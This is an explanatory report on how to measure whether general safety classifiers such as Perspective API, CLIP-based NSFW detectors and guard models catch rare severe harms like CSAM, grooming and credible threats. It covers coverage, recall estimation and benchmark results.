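# How well general safety classifiers detect specific severe harms

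## What general safety classifiers score and how detection is measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content, such as a comment, an image or a chatbot's reply, is to be harmful. Many of the most widely used classifiers are general, meaning that they score a broad category such as toxicity, adult content or "unsafe". Platforms use them to choose which posts a moderator should look at, AI developers use them to clean training data and check chatbots' replies, and creators of public datasets use them to tag images and text.

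Platforms, developers and dataset builders also rely on these scores to catch much rarer and graver material, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or a credible threat to kill someone. A good overall result does not show whether a filter catches such material. Suppose a platform holds 10,000 items that break its rule against unsafe content, and its filter catches 9,900 of them. The vendor can truthfully report that the filter catches 99% of unsafe content. But if 100 of the 10,000 items are severe, the filter could have caught all of them or none, and the figure would still be 99%. Someone has to count the severe items separately, which requires knowing what the score represents and which of several measures to ask about.

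### From labelled examples to an action

Developers build a general classifier by collecting examples, having people label them, and training a model to predict the labels from the content. The trained model gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the model picks a threshold score above which items are flagged and decides what happens to flagged items.

Perspective API is the standard example of a general safety classifier for text. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run it as a free service since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make a reader leave the discussion. This definition suits comment threads under news articles. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that it focuses on harm to readers, who may leave and so go unheard.

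Raters apply that definition to each comment, and if six out of ten call it toxic, its label is 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes training one multilingual model on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, says the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Perspective also returns separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text.

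The Coral Project makes commenting software for news sites. A commenter whose draft scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a moderator to accept or reject. The Coral Project set the default threshold at 0.8, or 80%.

A Perspective score reflects how confident the model is that a comment belongs in a category, such as toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not measure how common the harm is, how severe it is, or how much raters agree. A comment scoring 0.95 is therefore not necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.75. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic.

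Hartmann and colleagues list other properties of Perspective that matter when setting a threshold. It scores each text alone, without the sender, the target or the earlier messages, and reads only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

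Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with migration. Its concept of toxicity will remain in use after that. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they note that Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its public competitions. Developers now also use guard models, which are classifiers that check the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Some of these, such as Llama Guard, take the definition of harm as a written policy, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harm.

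### Image scores and CLIP embeddings

The usual general measure for images is an NSFW ("not safe for work") score, a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture is to be pornographic or sexualised. One widely used version is built on CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with many dimensions (768 in the version used for NSFW scores). Training on a batch of N images and their N captions moves the embeddings of the N matching pairs closer together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs farther apart. After training, the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a cat" is close to that of an actual photo of a cat (*Generative Models*,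 2026). Cosine similarity measures this closeness. For two embeddings u and v, it equals u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and it reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

A very small network can classify an image from its embedding, because the embedding already carries much of what the picture shows. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built such a detector to tag their public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION says a Stanford researcher later found links to suspected CSAM in that dataset. To build the detector, they collected more than 682,000 images in five classes, counting three as NSFW (pornography, sexualised pictures and explicit cartoons) and two as safe (neutral pictures and ordinary drawings). None of the classes refers to age. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports that the finished model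 keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and uses a three-layer network to convert the encoder's embedding into one score between 0 and 1.

The detector marked 3% of the images in LAION-5B as NSFW. It is still in use, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes it as a tool for filtering datasets and instructs users to look through a sample of scores and set their own threshold.

### Counting catches and misses

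A hypothetical platform has one million posts, 100 of which contain a severe harm, and a general classifier flags 10,000 posts in total.

| | Severe harm | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 989,940 | 990,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly harmful (100 in a million, or 0.01%). Recall is the share of those items that the classifier flags (40 out of 100, or 40%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful (40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%). At that precision, moderators read 250 flagged posts for every severe one they find. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags (about 1%).

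Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly, is 98.998%, even though the classifier misses 60 of the 100 posts it is meant to find. Accuracy is high because nearly every item is harmless and the classifier correctly leaves most of those items alone. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99.99%, with a recall of zero.

Accuracy can fall even when a classifier catches more severe posts. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, so that the classifier flags 50,000 posts and catches 70 of the severe ones. Recall rises from 40% to 70%, but accuracy drops to about 95% and precision to 0.14%. An operator who tuned the filter for accuracy would undo the change and miss 30 more severe posts.

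Precision depends heavily on prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Figures from LAION show how much prevalence affects precision. Before moving to CLIP embeddings, Schuhmann and colleagues trained a different image classifier and tested it on 1,000 hand-checked images from each of their five classes. It flagged 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. Three of the five classes were NSFW, so prevalence in the test was 60% and precision was about 95%. In a collection where one image in a hundred is NSFW, the same two rates give a precision of about 11%, so about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The 96.45% is also recall for sexual content as a whole, not for any narrower harm within that category.

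Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low whenever either one is low. For the invented platform it is 0.008. F1 is a fairer summary than accuracy when harm is rare, but it gives misses and false alarms fixed weights, which may not suit a harm where one miss can lead to a death.

All of these measures also need reference labels, the judgements that testers treat as correct. Raters' votes are enough for toxicity, but CSAM must be labelled by trained analysts with legal authority to view it. Good labels are hard to find even for ordinary pornography. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, published a hand-labelled test set but warned that the larger training set was only partly checked by hand and so could not be used for testing. Leu and colleagues audited three NSFW classifiers but did not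 compute how much explicit material each one missed, because they lacked properly annotated NSFW datasets.

The tests could measure only false alarms, on pictures that were all supposed to be safe. The CLIP-based detector wrongly flagged one of 11,685 photos without people. It flagged 7.5% of a set of web images showing people, and it flagged images of women far more often than images of men. The model and the threshold were the same in both tests, so an error rate from one collection is a poor guide to the error rate on another.

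Precision is easier to measure than recall because moderators already read the flagged items. To measure recall on the hypothetical platform, someone would have to find 60 harmful posts among 990,000 unflagged ones, which moderators would otherwise have no reason to read.

### The harms where a miss is costly

A severe harm is a narrow, usually rare category whose misses have very serious consequences. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) separates a hazard, which is a source or situation with the potential for harm, from the harm itself, which is the damage or loss to people. A classifier scores only the hazard, a text or an image, but a category's severity depends on what happens to someone afterwards. Five such categories come up repeatedly where operators use general classifiers as a safety net.

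CSAM consists of images and videos that show the sexual abuse and exploitation of children. Each one records a crime, and sharing it does further damage. In a Canadian Centre for Child Protection survey described in Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018), survivors said the sharing deepened their shame and sense of powerlessness. Detection can also interrupt ongoing abuse. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, notes an overlap between people who produce or distribute such images and people who abuse children directly.

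Grooming means slowly building a child's trust to prepare for abuse. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) stress the value of detecting it early, since a missed conversation may be the last chance to act before the abuse begins. The signs form a pattern across many messages, any one of which may seem friendly.

Incitement to violence and credible threats are severe because an attack may follow, sometimes within hours. Most sentences about killing are jokes, lyrics or talk about video games, so it is hard to tell which ones are credible. In text about suicide and self-harm, the person in danger is often the writer. François and colleagues describe a trade-off in which flagging too little misses real crises and flagging too much puts vulnerable young people under surveillance when they look for support. Almost everyone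 who reads instructions for making weapons will do nothing with them, but one capable reader could kill a great many people, especially with biological or chemical weapons.

### Hash matching

For CSAM, platforms can use hash matching, which doesn't require judging what a picture shows. A hash function computes a short string, called a hash, from a file, and the platform compares it with a list of hashes of files that experts have verified as illegal. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes, by contrast, are similar for similar images. Ofcom gives a simplified example of a perceptual hash that turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Two images match if their 25-digit strings differ by less than a set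 tolerance.

PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool from 2009 that dominates the field, works similarly. According to Microsoft, it converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square, which lets it recognise a known picture even after someone has altered it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, supplies hashes for comparison, and Microsoft gives the tool to qualified organisations for free.

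Hash matching finds only material that is already known, because it compares whole pictures and not their subjects. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two near-identical photos of different hamburgers may. A new image of abuse therefore can't be matched until someone finds it, verifies it and adds its hash to the list, even if the list already covers other images of the same child. François and colleagues point out that new images are also the most likely to show a child who is being abused now. People write grooming conversations and suicidal messages afresh each time, so there is nothing to put on a list.

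### Why general scores fill the gap

To find new material, an operator needs a model that generalises, and the direct way to build one is to train it on real examples of the harm. A few organisations with access to verified abuse images have done this. Most developers cannot, because the law usually forbids them to hold such images. Grooming conversations and messages from people in crisis are not illegal to hold in the same way, but they are scarce and private.

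General safety classifiers can be used without labelled examples of a specific severe harm. Perspective was free to use, answered in about a tenth of a second and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. LAION's detector has a free licence, and Schuhmann and colleagues completed the most compute-intensive step, computing CLIP embeddings for more than five billion images, in one week on 32 graphics processors. Nobody had to possess an illegal image to build either tool. An operator with no labelled examples of a severe harm can therefore still score every item and use the score as a proxy, or stand-in measure, for that harm.

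Hartmann and colleagues argue that many researchers chose Perspective because others had already used it, and that some used its toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or chatbot safety without mentioning that these are different categories. Perspective did poorly even on incivility, which should be a fairly easy case because it is similar to rudeness. When researchers compared its scores on congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility, the F1 score was at most 0.33 at every threshold, so precision and recall were never both above a third.

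## Checking whether the severe harm falls inside the classifier's category

Developers train a general classifier on one definition of harm, but operators often adopt it as a safety net for a different harm. Anyone assessing the classifier should first write down the definition of the severe harm, compare it with the classifier's definition, and list cases that meet only one of them. This needs no test data and can show within an hour or two that the classifier is unsuitable.

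Google Cloud's *Moderate text* documentation gives typical definitions of harmful text categories. Its definition of toxic content is almost word for word the same as Jigsaw's. It defines violent text as text that depicts violence against a person or group, or describes gore, and sexual text as text that refers to sexual acts or is otherwise lewd. The table uses invented examples to compare these categories, and the NSFW score for images, with five severe harms.

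| Severe harm | Nearest general category | Harmful but outside the category | In the category but not the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Sexual text | A polite message asking a child to keep a chat secret | Explicit flirting between adults |
| CSAM | NSFW image | Abuse imagery without nudity | Legal adult pornography |
| Credible threat | Toxic text | "I know when your shift ends" | An insult that threatens no one |
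| Suicidal crisis | Toxic text | A calm goodbye to friends | A rant about a bad day |
| Weapons instructions | Violent text | A dry laboratory procedure | A murder scene in a novel |

The filter will miss cases in the third column and raise false alarms on cases in the fourth. If experts on the harm can easily find more cases for the third column, the filter probably has a serious gap.

Sometimes a classifier's published definition is too vague to show whether it includes a specific harm. Q16, a widely used image classifier, sorts pictures into morally positive and morally negative ones. To find out what those labels cover, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, examined Q16's training images, where "morally negative" included harm, inequality, degradation and deception. This let them match Q16 to specific categories such as violence and self-harm, but not sexual content.

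### Scores labelled "severe"

The "severe toxicity" scores that some services return may not measure severe harm. According to the documentation of the *perspective package*, software for querying Perspective, Jigsaw built Perspective's score with the same method as its ordinary toxicity score but trained it to recognise comments that crowdworkers had called "very toxic". The *Text classifiers* page of Moderation API, a commercial vendor, describes its severe toxicity label as very toxic text with severe profanity or racism.

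Both labels measure how offensive the language is. For a safety net, severity depends on what may happen to a person afterwards, which neither definition includes.

The severe score solves a real problem with ordinary toxicity scores, which react strongly to swearing. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, tested Perspective on real posts in which people swore without hostility, for instance to praise nurses. Perspective gave 61% of these posts a toxicity score above 0.9. A score that is less sensitive to friendly swearing will raise fewer of these false alarms, but there is no reason to expect it to catch "I know when your shift ends", which contains no offensive words.

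Perspective's separate threat score is a better starting point for finding credible threats. A classifier's definition of "threat" still needs checking. Moderation API's threat label, for example, also includes bullying and aggressive language, so an angry insult could score high on it.

### How coverage limits recall

Coverage is the share of a severe harm that falls inside the category the classifier was built to detect. It sets a limit on recall that no improvement inside the category can remove. Every harmful item is either inside the category or outside it, so recall on the harm is a weighted average of two rates:

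recall on the harm = coverage × recall inside the category + (1 − coverage) × flag rate outside it

Both rates cover only items that are truly harmful. Recall inside the category is the share of severe items in the category that the classifier flags, which may be much lower than its recall on the category as a whole. The flag rate outside is the share of severe items outside the category that it flags, perhaps because they resemble content it was trained to flag.

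Suppose 70% of harmful items fall inside the classifier's category, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Its recall on the harm is then 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 64.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful items, it misses 355, and 285 of those are outside the category. Even if the classifier caught every item inside the category, recall would be only 71.5%.

An operator can estimate coverage by taking a set of known cases, such as past incidents that experts have confirmed, and marking each one as inside or outside the classifier's definition. The estimate is reliable only if the set is representative. If past cases were found because the classifier flagged them, nearly all of them will be inside its category and the estimate will be far too high.

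The flag rate outside the category varies greatly, so it has to be measured. *Going PLACES* (2026) ran ShieldGemma 2, an image moderation model, on AI-generated images that participants had judged harmful. The model scores images for violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but not for hate. It still flagged 44% of the images that participants had labelled as hate symbols, hate groups or harassment, though some of these may also have shown violence, which the model does cover. In the worked example, a flag rate of 44% instead of 5% would raise recall from 64.5% to about 76%. A matching category name doesn't guarantee good recall, since sexually explicit images were the hardest for ShieldGemma 2 to detect even though it has a category for them.

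Nudity detectors are at the other extreme. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on six image sets, each devoted to one kind of unsafe content. LAION's CLIP-based NSFW detector scored 0.852 on the pornography set, 0.081 on images of self-hanging and 0.000 on weapons. NudeNet, another popular nudity detector, scored 0.000 on both self-hanging and weapons. The paper calls these figures accuracy. But a detector that flags nothing would still be right about any harmless images in a set, so scores of exactly zero suggest that only unsafe images counted and that the figures are in effect the share of unsafe images flagged.

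A classifier with a broad definition of harm can still miss most harmful images. *T2Vs Meet VLMs* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 10,000 images, half of them harmful, in ten categories ranging from violence to misinformation. NudeNet, which looks only for nudity, flagged 2.7% of the harmful images. Q16 covers a much broader range of harms but flagged only 11.4%. A commercial service from Hive AI flagged 52.4%. Three copies of GPT-4V produced the reference labels by debating each image, so the labels are weaker than human ones. The same procedure agreed with human ratings on 82.5% of an older image set, and labelling errors on that scale could not explain Q16's low recall.

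### How an average hides a failure

Even when a category fully covers the severe harm, a classifier may do well on the category overall and badly on the severe part. Suppose the severe harm makes up 1% of a category, and the classifier's recall is 60% on that 1% and 96% on everything else. Its overall recall is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9564, or about 95.6%, which is less than half a percentage point below its recall on everything else.

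Severe harms are often a small part of a larger class because there is too little data to give them their own. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models on seven categories, merged from the twelve hazards in the public MLCommons AILuminate standard. There was too little public training data on child sexual abuse and on weapons for separate classes, so they grouped child sexual abuse with ordinary explicit material under "sexual content", and weapons with violent crime under "physical harm". This is a reasonable way to train a small model, but a good score for "sexual content" is then very little evidence that the model detects child abuse material.

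Results by category are useful only if they include recall. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, tested guard models on chatbot responses. On sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 73.3% but a recall of only 12.1%. Marking every response as safe would have given almost the same accuracy, 72.5%. Recall also varied widely between classifiers. On 60 unsafe responses about suicide and self-harm, it was 91.7% for Qwen3Guard, 23.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 5.0% for PolyGuard, so how much of this material an operator catches could depend heavily on which of the three they choose.

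### The same fault in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification, where a labelled class contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model performs differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples in which a radiologist labelled the subgroups.

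One model that detects hip fractures on X-rays had a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 98.1% on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, the model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

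A more worrying case involved pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for patients without one. The model seemed to rely partly on the drain, which is easy to see and was present in 80% of the positive cases, so it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger. A text classifier that learns to recognise threats by their swearing would similarly miss threats that are calmly worded.

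Oakden-Rayner and colleagues associate such failures with subgroups that are rare, poorly labelled or visually subtle, and with misleading cues like the drain. Severe harms online tend to be rare and poorly labelled, and grooming is subtle as well. They tried three ways of finding weak subgroups:

- **Schema completion:** Experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This gives a direct figure for each one but misses any subgroup that nobody thought of.
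- **Error auditing:** An expert reads through the model's mistakes and looks for patterns, which is how the chest drains came to light. Very rare subgroups may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice.
- **Clustering:** An algorithm groups the test cases by the model's internal representation of them, and an expert inspects groups with high error rates. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate the known subgroups.

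Schema completion is the natural choice for a safety classifier because the operator already knows which severe harm matters. Error auditing is harder than in medicine because every case in the radiologist's test set was already labeled, whereas the items a platform misses are among unflagged posts that no one has reviewed.

The problem persists in medicine. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that most methods for protecting weak subgroups assume that somebody has already labelled them. Medicine does have a stronger norm about reporting, though. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets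 for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that evaluating on subsets is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### What UnsafeBench measured

UnsafeBench is the most detailed comparison of image classifiers by category. Qu and colleagues turned 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E into 158 search phrases, then used these to collect real pictures from LAION-5B and AI-generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Removing unclear images left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The set contains no CSAM, so its results for sexual images don't apply to that harm.

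They tested five conventional classifiers: Q16, NudeNet, LAION's NSFW detector, the safety filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MultiHeaded, which has separate outputs for five kinds of content. They also tested three vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in words: GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

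Qu and colleagues used each classifier's documentation and training data to decide which categories it covers, then scored it only on those. NudeNet, for example, has a score only for sexual images. Of the five conventional classifiers, only Q16 has an overall score for self-harm. The researchers assumed that the vision-language models cover all 11 categories. The results therefore don't show how often a classifier flags images outside the categories it covers. An operator who used NudeNet to filter all unsafe images would get much worse performance than its F1 of 0.624.

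The summary of findings gives an average F1 close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Elsewhere the paper gives "below 0.5" for those last three categories, which fits its detailed results better. The averages in this table come from those detailed results. The last column is the F1 that a classifier would get by flagging every image.

| Category | Classifiers scored | Share of images unsafe | Average F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
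|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 5 | 52% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sexual | 7 | 65% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Harassment | 5 | 22% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Hate | 5 | 16% | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The last column shows that F1 scores are not comparable across these categories. F1 depends on precision, which depends on prevalence, and unsafe images were four times as common in the sexual category as in the hate category. A classifier that caught 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones in both categories would have an F1 of 0.84 for sexual images and 0.56 for hate. Much of the reported gap could therefore come from this difference in prevalence. But the actual average for hate, 0.35, is well below 0.56, so these classifiers probably have some extra difficulty with hate.

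For a safety net, recall matters more than F1, but Qu and colleagues report enough to calculate it only for hate and only for two classifiers. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images (69.4% recall) and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% (85.6% recall) but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Q16 has the higher F1 (0.533 against 0.423) although it missed about twice as many hateful images, so an operator choosing between them by F1 would pick the one that catches less hate. Both classifiers missed the same 58 images, some of which showed neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

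A classifier's recall within a category can also depend on the style of the material. On sexual images, the F1 of Stable Diffusion's filter was 0.833 for real pictures but 0.727 for AI-generated ones, and the F1 of LAION's detector was 0.783 and 0.678 respectively. Misses were common among images in an artistic style and among grids of small pictures.

To widen coverage, many researchers treat an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. This combination had an F1 of 0.665 across the categories that the two classifiers cover. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA on 80% of their images and got an F1 of 0.844 on the rest, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside image sets, LLaVA and GPT-4V scored almost the same, at 0.836 and 0.830, so much of LLaVA's advantage came from being tested on images like those it was trained on.

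### Newer benchmarks and written definitions

Later models have not closed the gap. When Xu and colleagues ran newer models on UnsafeBench, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.703 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.484. Their own model, built for the task, reached 0.714. These accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a kind of harm that most image categories leave out. It focuses on images that are dangerous because of what they help someone do, such as a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow or a forged record. These images don't have to look violent or sexual. The study tested safety detectors on 500 AI-generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

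| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful images about as often as harmless ones, so its flags were no help in detecting this harm. Llama Guard 4 did much better when it was also given the request that had produced the image, but a platform does not have that request when a user uploads a finished image.

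The last two rows show how much the definition matters for the same model. With the general policy, GPT-5.4 read a description of ten areas of risk and made a single judgement. With the other policy, it checked separately whether the image had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the image's presentation supported that harm, and whether context made it harmless. Recall was 28 percentage points higher with the separate checks, with no additional false alarms. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the same researchers designed both the checks and the benchmark around one list of harmful functions.

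Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, found a similar effect with real rules, including Meta's content standards. When they gave the model Gemma 4 the text of Meta's rules and asked it to find violations, recall was 16.5%. When they broke each rule into small yes-or-no checks and had software combine the answers, recall was 70.0%. Their test was stricter than simple flagging because the system also had to identify which rule an image broke.

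An operator can raise the coverage of a model that accepts written instructions by replacing a broad word like "unsafe" with a precise definition of the severe harm. The effect depends heavily on the model. Yeh and colleagues asked several models whether an image was harmful, first without a definition and then with one. GPT-4V's recall rose from 29.7% to 64.1%, while the share of harmless images it correctly passed fell only from 99.0% to 93.1%. InstructBLIP's recall doubled to 81.4%, but it then wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless images. CogVLM's recall fell from 10.1% to 0.6%.

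## Estimating recall when the harm is very rare

To measure recall on a live platform, the operator has to estimate how many unflagged items are harmful. That is difficult when the harm is very rare, because even a large sample of unflagged items may contain no examples of it.

Suppose a platform holds 10 million items and its general classifier flags 200,000 of them. Moderators review every flagged item and confirm that 400 contain a particular severe harm. They also check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged items and find nothing harmful. Even with no harm found in that sample, the classifier's recall could be as low as 4%.

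### What the flagged items can show

Precision on this platform is 400 out of 200,000, or 0.2%. The flagged items can't show recall, because moderators would have found the same 400 whether the other 9.8 million items contained five harmful ones or 50,000. Counts of removed posts don't show recall either. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a rise in hate speech takedowns could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a policy change.

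Estimating recall requires the number of harmful items caught as well as the number missed, and reviewing flagged items gives the number caught. If 200,000 items are too many to review, moderators can check a random sample, but then the figure of 400 caught also becomes an estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 harmful items, and a count that small is consistent with any total from about 240 to 620.

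### A random sample of unflagged items

The most direct way to estimate the number of misses is to have experts label a random sample of unflagged items, then multiply the harmful share of the sample by the total number of unflagged items. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n items includes no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if all n items are harmless, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

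On the hypothetical platform, the classifier may have missed up to 9,800 harmful items (3/3,000, or 0.1%, of 9.8 million). Recall may therefore be as low as 400 / (400 + 9,800), or 3.9%. The table shows how many random unflagged items moderators would have to check, without finding a harmful one, to rule out a recall below a given level.

| Minimum recall to show | Most items the classifier can have missed | Clean unflagged items needed |
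|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 8,200 |
| 50% | 400 | 73,500 |
| 75% | 133 | 220,000 |
| 90% | 44 | 660,000 |
| 95% | 21 | 1,400,000 |

Reviewing 660,000 items at ten seconds each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one person. If recall were exactly 90%, the test would still probably fail, because the sample would contain three of the 44 missed items on average and would contain none only about one time in 20. For the sample to contain no missed items four times in five, the classifier could miss no more than three items in total, which is a recall above 99%.

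Small samples also make the best single estimate of recall almost meaningless. The estimate is 100% if none of the 3,000 sampled items is harmful, but a single harmful item raises the estimated number of misses to 3,267 and lowers estimated recall to 11%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on searching large document collections, explains that this kind of estimate is biased, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true recall.

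The bias can be very large when the harm is rare. Suppose the classifier has missed 1,000 items, so that its recall is 29%. About three in four samples of 3,000 would contain none of them and give an estimate of 100%. The average estimate over all possible samples would be about 76%. An operator should therefore report the lowest recall that the sample can't rule out, here 3.9%, alongside any single estimate.

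Reviewers' mistakes matter more as the harm gets rarer. In a sample of 660,000, each harmful item represents about 15 in the whole unflagged pool. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless item in 100,000 harmful, a classifier with perfect recall would appear to have a recall of about 80%. A second expert can correct this with little work by checking each item the first reviewer called harmful, but this won't catch harmful items that the first reviewer overlooked.

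A language model could now read 660,000 posts far more cheaply than people. But Wei and colleagues warn that using only classifiers to label the sample introduces bias, because classifiers make mistakes too. If neither the filter nor the language model flags a coded threat, the check will count it as harmless. Experts would still need to read some of the posts the language model cleared.

### Elusion tests and prevalence reports

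Lawyers use the same method in document review. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection for relevant documents, and often uses a classifier for the first sort. Reviewers then run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the classifier discarded. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

The test works well when relevant documents are fairly common. Suppose a classifier returns 8,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000 documents. If reviewers find 30 relevant documents in a sample of 3,000 discarded ones, elusion is 1%, about 900 relevant documents are missing, and recall is about 90%. Allowing for chance, recall is between roughly 86% and 93%. On the hypothetical platform, the same sample size gave a recall range of 4% to 100%.

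Readers can easily mistake a low elusion rate for high recall. The platform could truthfully report an elusion rate of 0.1% or less even though the classifier may have missed 96% of the harm. Multiplying the elusion rate by the number of unflagged items shows how many harmful items the classifier may have missed, which readers can then compare with the number it found.

Some large platforms measure the prevalence of content that breaks their rules. As far as Wei and colleagues knew, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published such figures in 2023. Facebook samples content that people have seen on the site and labels it to estimate how much breaks the rules. For example, it has reported that about 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech.

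An operator can estimate recall from prevalence. If moderators have removed 6,000 hateful posts and a sample suggests that 2,000 are still visible, recall is 6,000 out of 8,000, or 75%. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already do this internally. But this is the recall of the whole moderation system, which also catches posts through user reports, so the classifier's own recall may be much lower. A sample of what people have seen also gives more weight to popular posts, so a grooming message with one reader would hardly ever appear in it.

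Prevalence sampling also becomes impractical for rare harms. To estimate a harmful share p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, moderators need to label about 96/p random items, or about 48,000 when 2 in 1,000 are harmful. If 44 of 9.8 million unflagged items are harmful, the formula gives 21 million, more than twice the size of the pool. Even after correcting for the pool's limited size, moderators would have to read about two thirds of it.

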